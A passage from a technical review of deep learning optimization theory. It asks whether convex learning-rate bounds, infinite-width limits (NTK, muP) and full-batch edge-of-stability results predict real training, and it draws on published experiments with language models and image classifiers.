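Defazio tested the original bound for averaged weights. Averaged weights usually perform badly in network training, but the Schedule-Free method makes them usable by computing each gradient at a point close to the running average, and it needs no learning-rate decay. Defazio took the loss curve of a 500-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and fitted c + a/√(t + b) to the part between 5% and 15% of the run. The fitted formula predicted the rest of the curve almost exactly.

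Defazio points out that the loss does not fall as 1/√t within a run that uses an ordinary schedule. This is consistent with Bu and colleagues' results because they compared the final losses of separate runs. The constant b, which allows for a different start, has no counterpart in the theorem.

### Does this confirm the theory or a formula?

An extrapolation of 80 times is good evidence for a formula with two constants. It is weaker evidence that the exponent is exactly one half, because a rival formula fits some of the same data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text, in a study often called Chinchilla after its largest model. Bu and colleagues fitted the reconstructed losses with a line in 1/√(number of tokens) for each of 15 model sizes, and R² was at least 0.978 every time. Schaipp and colleagues use a different formula for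 the same study, with constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024:

loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/M^0.366

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of training tokens.

If the second formula were exactly right, a line in 1/√M would still closely fit the losses of a 2-billion-parameter model at 10, 40, 100 and 300 billion tokens, with an R² of 0.996 and no error above 0.01. A high R² is therefore a poor test of the exponent. The two formulas' predictions differ more in longer runs. For this model at 3 trillion tokens, the line that Bu and colleagues fitted predicts a loss of 2.20, while the second formula predicts 2.15.

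Another rival, the multi-power law, predicts the effect of the schedule, including the cooldown, without assuming convexity. Luo, Wen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 on the basis of measured loss curves. It starts with a power law in the sum of all the learning rates so far, and subtracts an amount for each decrease in the rate. With constants fitted on a few schedules, it predicts the loss under schedules of other shapes and lengths. Minimizing the predicted loss gives a schedule that resembles WSD and does better than cosine. The law has seven constants, including the exponents, so its success is less surprising than that of a formula with three.

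In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more theoretical alternative, in which the best schedule depends on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the model. They prove that with a fixed shape such as cosine or linear decay, greater capacity speeds up improvement only up to a threshold. The convex bound yields linear decay whatever the task, so an experiment that varied task difficulty could provide evidence for one theory over the other.

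The prediction about the peak learning rate has less support than the prediction about the loss. The bound implies that the best peak rate is proportional to T^−0.5, where T is the run length. Bu and colleagues list earlier studies that found exponents of −0.125, several values from −0.32 to −0.70, or no dependence on run length. For a run four times as long, the bound implies that the best rate is halved. The earlier findings imply that it is multiplied by 0.84, multiplied by between 0.38 and 0.64, or unchanged.

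Part of the disagreement may arise because the best learning rate is hard to measure. In the fitted formula, a peak rate 1.5 times too high or too low raises the excess loss by only 8%. If the excess is 0.2, that is 0.016, which random variation between runs can easily hide. For the same reason, an accurate prediction of the loss does not show that the predicted learning rate is the best one.

The evidence is strongest for the way the bound combines the learning rates, because experimenters changed the schedule and the loss changed largely as predicted. It is much weaker for the roles of D and G. Testing those roles would require an intervention such as changing the starting distance.

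### Schedules that differ between convex problems and networks

Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, report results that seem to contradict the agreement. They searched thousands of schedule shapes for a small image classifier and a language model with 8 million parameters, and tuned the peak rate separately for each shape. They calculated the best schedule directly for linear regression, which is a convex problem.

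The best schedule for linear regression has no warmup and keeps a high, nearly flat learning rate for most of the run before dropping sharply. But both networks did best with a warmup lasting 10–30% of the run, followed by a gentler decay. The researchers therefore urge "extreme caution" in applying principles from convex optimization to networks, especially to the early and middle parts of training.

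The result is a good reason to doubt that networks resemble convex problems in general. It is weaker evidence against the bound of Defazio and colleagues, which covers the hardest convex problems and supports a steady decay over the whole run. The decay that suited the networks is closer to this steady decay than to the best schedule for linear regression. In the regression problem, the gradient noise also shrinks along with the loss. Schaipp and colleagues found that the bound favours WSD over cosine in this situation, and the best schedule for linear regression does look like WSD without a warmup.

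The simplest version of the bound doesn't account for warmup because it assumes the same cap on the gradient at every step. Defazio and colleagues record the gradients in one run and use them to calculate a schedule for the next. Each step gets a weight of 1/‖gₜ‖², and its learning rate is proportional to that weight times the sum of all later weights. If the gradients are large at the start, the first steps get small rates, so the schedule includes a warmup. They report that these schedules improve on linear decay, which suggests that the sizes of the gradients matter roughly as the bound predicts.

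Naganuma and colleagues also trained their networks for only 1,000 or 1,600 steps, while the formula of Bu and colleagues became accurate after about 2,500 steps in GPT-2. When they varied the length of the language-model runs, the best peak learning rate showed no clear pattern and moved only between two neighbouring values on their grid. Those values differ by a factor of 1.58, so under 1/√T scaling, the best rate should move one place only when the run becomes about 2.5 times as long. They also found that stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, favoured schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer. This is harder to reconcile with the bound, which has no term for weight decay.

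### Possible reasons for the agreement

Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why a convex theory fits non-convex training. The loss may be close enough to convex along the path of training, which Bu and colleagues note is all the proof requires. The third term of the bound involves only comparisons among the weights visited during training, not the solution. In the WSD example with 10,000 steps, this term accounts for about 92% of the drop in the bound during the cooldown. The drop could therefore still hold for a network such as GPT-2, where the comparison with the endpoint of an earlier run failed. But Tran and colleagues checked only consecutive weights within a run, and the proof also relies on comparisons between weights thousands of steps apart.

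Another possibility is that the agreement depends mainly on gradients that stay large. For a single weight with loss hw²/2 and gradient noise of variance σ², the average loss at a small constant rate η settles at about ησ²/4, so lowering the rate tenfold eventually lowers this loss tenfold. The "river valley" picture of Wen and colleagues (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. At a high rate, the weights make progress along the floor of a valley, but bouncing between its walls hides this progress until the cooldown reduces the bouncing. Defazio points out that such a valley can be convex, so this picture is compatible with the convex theory. However, the drop in loss during the cooldown is weak evidence for the theorem on its own, since a much simpler model also produces it. The predicted size of the cut in the learning rate for longer runs is better evidence, because the idea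 of reducing noise at the end of training does not imply a specific size.

Schaipp and colleagues suggest that the gradients may stay large because the mini-batches are noisy, or because the loss has sharp creases where the slope changes abruptly, as in their problem with two weights. An experiment with much larger batches could help distinguish these explanations. The drop during the cooldown should shrink if noise is responsible, whereas sharp creases would produce it even with exact gradients.

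## Do infinite-width results predict how finite networks train?

Theories of infinite width address why Bu and colleagues could reuse a small model's learning rate in much larger ones, which the convex bound cannot explain. The width n of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer, and theorists calculate what happens to training as n goes to infinity. The result depends on how they rescale the network as n grows. One choice leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which makes training easy to analyse but describes practical networks poorly. Another leads to the maximal update parametrization (μP), which practitioners use to set learning rates for large language models.

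Both limits can start from the same network. With one hidden layer and a single number x as input, it is

f(x) = c Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

where the sum runs over the n hidden units, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as random numbers of size about 1. The values φ(uᵢx) are the network's features. The NTK limit sets the factor c to 1/√n, and μP in effect sets it to 1/n.

### The neural tangent kernel

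The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at about 1 at any width, because the n terms start with random signs and largely cancel, leaving a sum of about √n. But gradient descent moves all the weights in directions that change the output the same way, so their effects add up. If every weight moves by δ, the output changes by about n·δ/√n, or √n·δ. To change the output by 1, each weight therefore only has to move by about 1/√n. With 10,000 hidden units, weights that start at about 1 move by about 0.01, and the features hardly change.

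When the weights move so little, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩

The gradient here is with respect to the weights. This approximation is linear in the weights, though not in the input, so a squared-error loss becomes convex. The kernel is the inner product

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(w₀, x), ∇f(w₀, x′)⟩

and it measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. In the limit the kernel stays fixed during training. With very small steps, the list r of errors on the training examples then follows dr/dt = −Kr, up to a constant, where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples. If K has no zero eigenvalue, every error shrinks exponentially to zero.

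This explained why gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly in very wide networks even though the loss is not convex. However, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that great width is not essential. Multiplying a model's output by a large factor makes almost any model train in this way, provided its output starts near zero. They call this lazy training because the weights barely need to move.

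Some predictions of the NTK hold for finite networks. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that a finite network's test error approaches the kernel's when the learning rate is low enough. According to *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), the match between a task's labels and the network's initial kernel ranks tasks well by how hard they are for deep networks. The kernel can therefore indicate which of two tasks is harder even when it predicts the error on either one poorly.

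### Where the kernel fails

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared how quickly networks and their kernels improve with more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in small synthetic images. They also trained two linear versions on the same task, the linear approximation of that finite network and the infinite-width kernel. In each case the test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images.

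| Model in the study by Vyas and colleagues | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Linear approximation of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times |

The kernel therefore overestimates how much data the network needs, and the gap widens as the dataset grows. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width from 64 to 16 or 1,024, raised or lowered the learning rate, or used full-batch training. They tested only two image tasks in detail and do not claim the result holds for every dataset.

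The theorem is still correct, and the same experiments showed its effect at extreme widths. With 1,000 training images of house numbers, widening the network to as many as 4,096 channels first lowered the test error and then raised it towards the kernel's. This is consistent with the Discretization Hypothesis, because a different infinite limit preserves the benefit lost in this one. Vyas and colleagues point out that the NTK applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but practical networks are almost always much narrower than that.

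Fixing the features makes the mathematics tractable, but it leaves out feature learning, which matters for the result. Suppose the label depends on only two of a thousand directions in the input. A network can turn its input weights towards those two directions during training, but a fixed kernel cannot adapt to them, because it is chosen without using the labels. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) makes this point about low-dimensional structure in general.

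### How large should an update be?

The other limit requires features to change by a constant amount at any width. In the network above, the moves δ must then be about 1 instead of 1/√n. The output changes by about ncδ, so this change stays at about 1 only if c is 1/n. The gradient for each weight is also about 1/n, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n to produce moves of size 1.

Training software usually has no factor c. Practitioners can get the same effect with SGD by starting the output weights at size 1/n and using a learning rate of ηn for the input weights and η/n for the output weights. Standard practice instead starts the output weights at about 1/√n and uses one learning rate η for everything. Each output weight then moves by about η in line with its feature, so together they change the output by about ηn. To keep that change bounded as n grows, η has to shrink as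 1/n. But with 10,000 hidden units, that learning rate moves each input weight by only about a millionth per step, so the features barely change.

The rule is different for Adam, which moves each weight by about the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. A unit in a deeper layer adds up n such moves, so μP divides the learning rate for these layers by n.

Under μP, a given learning rate η has about the same effect on the features at every width. As the network widens, the graph of final loss against η should approach a fixed curve, and the best η should settle at a fixed value. A researcher could then tune η on a narrow network and use it for a wide one.

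### The test on language models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) first checked this on small networks in *Tensor Programs V*. When the width of a simple image classifier rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten with standard scaling but stayed the same with μP. They then tuned several settings on small models, including the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights, and copied the values to larger ones.

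| Model trained | Model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Result with μP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Same as tuning the large model directly | Median quality score 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one full training run | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3 variant, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of a full training run | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with original settings |

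The GPT-3 result is the most impressive but the least well controlled. The μP model did about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. However, Yang and colleagues discovered after the experiments that the comparison model encoded word positions differently. They had also trained the μP model at higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging. Either difference could explain part of the gain.

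The translation experiment is better controlled. The same amount of computation was enough for five trials on the large model or 64 on the small one, and the researchers repeated the whole search 25 times. Copying the small model's settings to the large one without μP made training diverge.

These experiments are good evidence for the scaling rules. Yang and Hu had derived the rules for SGD in 2021 to get feature learning at infinite width, so nobody fitted them to these results. The experiments also compared the rules with a clear alternative, standard scaling, and changing the scaling removed most of the drift in the best learning rate. Yang and colleagues also found that, with fixed settings, wider models consistently matched or beat narrower ones during training, except for a brief period early on, at widths up to 32,768.

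### Why does the best learning rate settle so soon?

The theory behind these tests describes a limit, and convergence in the limit does not mean that a network of width 256 is wide enough. Yang and colleagues also noted that the small network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large network's, but if its loss has also converged, there is no reason to train the large network. Transfer is therefore useful only if the best learning rate converges at a much smaller width than the loss does.

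*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a precise condition for when a learning rate tuned on a narrow network transfers well to a wide one. Let a be the gap between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width, and let b be the corresponding gap between the best learning rates. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss by about b². If the narrow network's loss curve lies within about a of the infinite-width curve, its best learning rate can be off by at most about √a. The extra loss from transfer is then at most about a, which is no better than the loss gap itself. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if b shrinks faster than √a, and they proved that this is also the condition for transfer to take less computation than tuning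 the large model directly.

In a small Llama-style language model trained with Adam, the loss gap was estimated to shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the model's width. At that rate, increasing the width from 128 to 2,048 would cut the loss gap to about a quarter, while the general argument guarantees only that the error in the learning rate falls by about half. In the experiment, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was nearly optimal at every larger width.

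μP alone does not ensure this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer under μP to decide whether points lie inside a ball, and the best learning rate converged only about as fast as √a. In another artificial task, the learning rate that was best up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. The one case in which they proved fast transfer is much simpler than a language model. It trains only the output weights, and the setting being transferred is a penalty on large weights, not a learning rate.

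### Three partial explanations

Hayou (2025) gave the first proof of learning-rate transfer in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. The proof covers networks with no nonlinear function between layers, trained by full-batch gradient descent on a squared-error loss. After any number of steps, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η whose coefficients approach fixed values as the width grows. After one step, only the linear term survives in the limit, so the loss is a parabola in η and its minimum is easy to calculate.

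Hayou proved that the best learning rate for one step approaches this limit with an error of order 1/√n or smaller, so quadrupling the width halves the bound on the error. In simulations, the error shrank at this rate up to a width of about 1,000 and then fell faster, for unknown reasons. For later steps, Hayou proved convergence without a rate, assuming that the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. Hayou also proved that with standard scaling the best one-step learning rate goes to zero as width grows, which fits the drift seen in practice. The proof supports the prediction in a simple case, but it does not explain why a width of a few hundred is enough for a language model.

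In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), Noci, Meterez and colleagues looked for a quantity that converges at smaller widths than the loss does. They measured sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss, which limits how large a stable step can be. Under μP, the suitably rescaled sharpness followed almost the same path at every width, even as the gap between the losses of narrow and wide networks grew. Under NTK scaling, sharpness differed between widths, and the best learning rate did not transfer. They found this association between consistent sharpness and learning rate transfer in both image classifiers and GPT-2.

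Noci and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network. Under μP, its training equations do not contain the width. The width affects only the starting point, by an amount that shrinks on average as 1/√n. This makes a stable sharpness plausible, but they did not prove it for the whole run, and they accept that other factors may influence the best learning rate. Late in training, the sharpness came to depend on width and the best learning rate shifted slightly. It is encouraging that the two changed together, but the researchers did not vary the sharpness independently to see whether the best learning rate would change too.

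Ghosh and colleagues instead divided the decrease in loss between two sets of directions. At each step they picked out the directions in each weight matrix that changed the loss most. In the Llama-style model, 60 such directions per matrix produced most of the improvement, and their contribution hardly varied with width. The remaining directions improved the loss more in wider networks, but their contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. If the first set determines the best learning rate and the rest provide the benefit of width, the best learning rate can stay nearly the same while wider networks reach a lower loss.

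The evidence for this is qualitative. For the main comparison, an algorithm chose the number of directions by looking for a split with these properties, so finding one is less surprising. A comparison with Muon is more informative. Under Muon, the improvement was spread over many more directions and the learning rate transferred less well, as expected under this explanation.

### The challenge from weight decay

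The scaling argument for μP assumes that when a unit sums its inputs, the contributions from its random initial weights cancel, while those from weight updates do not. This assumption holds at the start of training, but *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Llama-style models and found that it soon fails.

Their measure is how strongly an update lines up with a layer's inputs, divided by how strongly the existing weights do. At the start of training, this ratio grows with the width n as √n, so μP makes updates smaller, relative to the weights, in wider networks. Later, the weights consist mostly of past updates, which line up with the inputs about as well as new ones do, and the ratio falls to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same relative size, but μP still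 makes them smaller in wider networks.

Weight decay corrects this error in practice. AdamW, in its usual implementation, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The weights eventually settle at a size where growth from the updates balances the decay, and the size of the updates relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). When a network is made 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16, so late updates become four times smaller relative to the weights if λ stays the same. Multiplying λ by 16, an approach called independent weight decay, keeps their relative size unchanged.

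Kosson and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and the learning rate transferred well only with independent weight decay, which cancelled μP's scaling for most of the run. μP then mainly made the early updates smaller, much like a longer warmup. To test this, they replaced μP's scaling with an exponential warmup. The learning rate transferred well in some runs, although the warmup needed tuning and training was slightly less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup did not work as well.

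This intervention is stronger evidence about the cause than another successful transfer would be. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies that support the same conclusion, in which transfer worked mainly early in training and needed changes to weight decay to last longer.

A defender of μP can reply that the theory never covered long runs. Yang and colleagues say in a footnote that their intuition assumes a width much larger than the training time, and they list weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. They also advise keeping weight decay independent of width. Following this advice gives independent weight decay under the original definition of AdamW, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, but in the usual implementation it gives the version that transfers badly. Weight decay also cannot be the only cause of learning-rate transfer,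 since the best learning rates in Hayou's networks converge without it. But Hayou's runs were short, and Kosson and colleagues also expect μP to work in short runs.

If the reply is right, the theorem still holds but explains less about how finite networks train. Kosson and colleagues trace part of the failure to batch size. Each batch held about a million tokens, while no layer had more than about 6,000 inputs. With so many examples in a batch, interference between them outweighs the effect that μP's argument relies on. The infinite-width limit instead keeps the batch fixed while the width grows, so the width eventually exceeds the batch size. The NTK limit has a similar problem, because it lets the width exceed the size of the dataset.

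### How much credit does the theory deserve?

μP was the main exhibit in the forum dispute over whether deep learning theory has achieved anything. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* notes that heuristic calculations with a toy model are enough to rederive it, and the argument above for one hidden layer is of this kind. It needs only the fact that n aligned terms add up to about n while n random ones add up to about √n. The successful transfers therefore support this simple argument more directly than they support the theorems about infinite networks.

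Experiment alone might also have found the rules, but probably with more work. A researcher who tunes a single learning rate at several widths will see the best value fall as width grows and can extrapolate the trend, but this won't reveal that the input layer has almost stopped learning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a standard language model of width 8,192 did worse than the μP version even after they tuned the standard model's learning rate. Finding the full rules by trial means choosing how the starting size of the weights and the learning rate should change with width for each of three kinds of layer. With only three candidates for each of these six choices, there are 729 combinations to compare at several widths.

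The theory narrowed this search and predicted that a stable learning rate was possible. Its stronger claims have held up less well. Yang and colleagues argued that μP should be the only scaling that allows transfer across width. Kosson and colleagues report that a simpler scheme by Everett and colleagues (2024), which keeps the standard starting weights and scales only each layer's learning rate, works at least as well in practice.

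## Do full-batch results hold for mini-batch training?

Many results about training assume that each step uses the whole dataset. In one of the best tested, the edge of stability, the curvature settles at 2/η during full-batch training, where η is the learning rate. Researchers have since repeated these curvature measurements with mini-batches.

### Where the limit 2/η comes from

Take a single weight w with the loss Sw²/2, where S is the curvature. The slope is Sw, so each step of gradient descent gives

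wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηS)wₜ

If S is 20 and η is 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8. The weight jumps across the minimum every time but lands closer to it, and after ten steps it is at 11% of its starting distance. If η is 0.11, each step multiplies w by −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far away as at the start. The change from convergence to divergence happens when the factor is −1, which is at S = 2/η.

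A quadratic loss with many weights splits into separate directions, each with its own curvature. Whether training diverges depends on the largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness. For other losses, the classical guarantee that the loss falls at every step requires the sharpness to stay everywhere below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

### Training at the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the stability limit is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic.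 After about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic it would have kept growing, but here it started falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

The same thing happened across a wide range of architectures and tasks. A low enough learning rate avoids it but makes training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

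The classical theorem still holds, but these results refute the usual account of why training works, in which practitioners pick a learning rate small enough for their network's curvature. In these runs the curvature adjusted to the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues confirmed this by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new edge at 300.

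Momentum also moves the limit as predicted. If each update includes a fraction m of the previous one, the limit for a quadratic is 2(1 + m)/η, and the sharpness settled there. These predictions contain no fitted constants. But with the cross-entropy loss commonly used for classification, the sharpness typically drops near the end of training. Very wide networks also sharpen less, which fits the NTK limit, where the curvature hardly changes.

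### Why the loss does not blow up

A loss with two weights, x and s, is enough to show what keeps training from diverging:

L = sx²/2 − ps

Here p is a positive constant. The weight s is the curvature in the x direction, and the term −ps makes the loss fall as s rises, so gradient descent heads towards sharper regions. The updates are

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηsₜ)xₜ

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η(p − xₜ²/2)

With η = 0.01 and p = 2, s rises by 0.02 per step while x is close to zero. Once s passes 200, the swings in x grow. At s = 202 they grow by 2% per step, or tenfold in about 116 steps. When x swings beyond 2 in either direction, p − x²/2 becomes negative and s starts to fall. Once s drops below 200, the swings shrink and the cycle repeats. The swings in x cancel out on average, but their effect on s does not, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley.

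Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived the same pair of equations for general losses, with x²/2 multiplied by a constant r that measures how quickly the sharpness changes between nearby weights. The classical analysis approximates the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is constant, but they also kept the cubic term, which describes how the curvature changes. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Unlike the two-weight example, a network has many other directions in which the loss can keep falling.

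The proof assumes that the sharpness tends to rise, without explaining why. It also assumes that only one direction reaches the limit at a time, but networks often have several directions at the limit at once.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, dealt with several directions by giving up on predicting each swing. They predict the path of the weights averaged over the swings. With one direction at the limit, the averaged weights follow

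dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where S(w) is now the sharpness at w and σ² is the variance of the swings. The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η:

σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

In the example with two weights, σ² = 2p = 4, so the swings are about 2. When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and a similar argument determines it. When no direction is at the limit, the equation reduces to gradient flow, the usual model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

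The researchers ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side on six architectures, including convolutional networks and a small transformer. The vision networks learned from part of CIFAR-10 and the others from an artificial sorting task. The central flow's weights generally stayed close to the real ones, much closer than gradient flow's did. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations in each direction and the smoothed loss curve. The oscillations raise the smoothed loss by σ²/η, where σ² is their variance and η is the learning rate.

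The limit 2/η was an input taken from the earlier experiments, so matching it isn't evidence for the theory. But the theory correctly predicted the path, the variances and the loss curve without being fitted to them, while gradient flow, the obvious alternative, got the path wrong. This is much stronger evidence than the resemblance between a convex bound and a loss curve.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues list several limitations. Their derivation is informal and doesn't cover mini-batches or momentum. Computing the flow takes so much compute that they could test only small networks. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, and at very high ones the real run can diverge, which the flow never does. It works better with squared error than with cross-entropy, and it may fail for networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, such as the widely used ReLU.

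### What settles at 2/η with mini-batches?

The standard check on the full-batch idealization is to train with mini-batches, and the original result does not hold there. The sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below 2/η, and it levels off lower for smaller batches.

To see why the full-batch limit might not apply, suppose a dataset has two examples, with losses 150w₁² and 150w₂². Each loss has a curvature of 300, but in a different direction, so their average has a curvature of 150 in both directions. At a learning rate of 0.01, full-batch gradient descent multiplies each weight by −0.5 at every step and converges. SGD with one example per batch multiplies one of the weights by −2 at every step and diverges, although the sharpness of the full loss is well below the full-batch limit of 200.

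Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore measured the curvature of each mini-batch loss along its own gradient. For a random batch B with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, they define

Batch Sharpness = E⟨g, Hg⟩ / E‖g‖²

Several kinds of image classifier were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with different batch sizes and learning rates. Whatever the batch size, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. The sharpness of the full loss stopped rising at the same time. Results were similar with 32,000 images and on a dataset of house numbers.

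A value of 2/η is not convincing on its own, because SGD can produce it for an unrelated reason. At a constant learning rate, noise eventually keeps the loss from falling further. On average, the gain from following the slope, η‖∇L‖², then equals the loss from overshooting, ½η²E⟨g, H̄g⟩, where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the full loss. Rearranging gives

E⟨g, H̄g⟩ / ‖∇L‖² = 2/η

This ratio is similar to Batch Sharpness, but it reaches 2/η even on a quadratic, whose curvature never changes. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the ratio was near 2/η for most of training, including while the network was still becoming sharper.

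Changing the settings in the middle of a run separated the two explanations. A higher learning rate should make the swings only somewhat larger if they come from noise alone, but if curvature is the limit, it should make the loss spike and drive the weights into a flatter region. Raising the learning rate caused such spikes, but only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. Shrinking the batch also caused them, and Batch Sharpness then settled near the limit again. The sharpness of the full loss was below both the old and the new limits, so it cannot explain the spikes.

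Andreyev and Beneventano also proved that training on a quadratic approximation of the losses is unstable when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin. Their experiments covered only image classification, mostly at constant learning rates, and did not include momentum or Adam.

### Why the full-batch sharpness is lower

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness by adding noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. Let ν² be the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction. The noise adds η²ν² to the average of x² at every step. But the sharpness can only hold steady if x² averages 2p/r, so the swings have to shrink slightly between one dose of noise and the next. They shrink only when the sharpness is below 2/η. Working out how far below gives

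gap = ηrν² / (4p)

Averaging over b examples divides the noise variance by b, so the gap should be proportional to 1/b if p and r stay the same.

In a small network with a limit of 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. Compared with the full batch, batches of 50 therefore lowered the sharpness by 17 and batches of 1,000 lowered it by 0.4. That is about a 40-fold difference, while the formula implies a 20-fold one, but a gap of 0.4 is hard to measure accurately. Across all batch sizes b, the gap fell as b^−1.27. In a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered the sharpness much more, from 202 to 131.

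The evidence supports the direction of the effect and, roughly, its dependence on batch size, but gives weaker support for the size of the gap. The predicted size is sensitive to the measured value of p, so Liao and colleagues scaled their prediction to match the gap at a batch size of 50 and compared only how the gap changed at other batch sizes.

Two findings by Andreyev and Beneventano are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. First, they found no power law relating batch size to the distance between the sharpness and 2/η, although measuring from 2/η rather than from the full-batch result may account for part of the disagreement. The second conflict is more serious. The formula depends on the gradient noise only through its variance, but when they added artificial noise modelled on that of SGD to full-batch gradients, the sharpness did not settle well below 2/η as it does with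 real mini-batches. It settled there only when they gave random weights to the training examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. An experiment that matched ν² exactly and varied only the curvature between batches would help settle this.

### Momentum has the opposite effect

With the full batch, momentum raises the limit on sharpness. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches it lowers the level at which Batch Sharpness settles, to about 2(1 − m)/η. (They average the ratio ⟨g, Hg⟩/‖g‖² over batches, a slightly different definition.) The difference is large at the common setting m = 0.9:

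| Training method | Quantity that settles | Level | Value for η = 0.005, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch, no momentum | Sharpness | 2/η | 400 |
| Full batch, momentum | Sharpness | 2(1 + m)/η | 760 |
| Mini-batches, no momentum | Batch Sharpness | 2/η | 400 |
| Small batches, momentum | Batch Sharpness | 2(1 − m)/η | 40 |
| Large batches, momentum | Batch Sharpness | 2(1 + m)/η | 760 |

With a momentum coefficient of m = 0.9, momentum nearly doubles the curvature that full-batch training tolerates, but cuts it to a tenth when batches are small. Momentum repeats each gradient in later updates, so the gradient's total effect is 1/(1 − m) times as large, as if the learning rate were ten times higher. In full-batch training, the gradients in the steepest direction change sign at every step, so the repeated parts partly cancel, whereas noise from separate small batches has no such pattern.

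"Small" here meant at most 16 examples per batch when training on 8,000 images. The level rises gradually with batch size between the two extremes. Andreyev and colleagues note that much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this middle range, for which they give no simple formula. Changing the settings mid-run again caused spikes, which suggests that training was close to a real limit. However, they have not proved that exceeding these levels of Batch Sharpness makes training with momentum unstable, and they treat it only as an indicator.

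The full-batch rules become accurate again when batches are large enough. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images and ten optimizers, most of them variants of momentum. They multiplied each learning rate by the total effect of a single gradient, which is 1/(1 − m) for standard momentum. After this correction, the curves of sharpness against learning rate almost coincided for all ten optimizers until training reached the edge. The optimizer determined where the edge was, but the tendency to sharpen seems to come from the network and its data. At low learning rates, sharpness ended up below its starting value, so the steady rise that Damian and colleagues assume does not always occur.

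### Does a new quantity rescue the theory?

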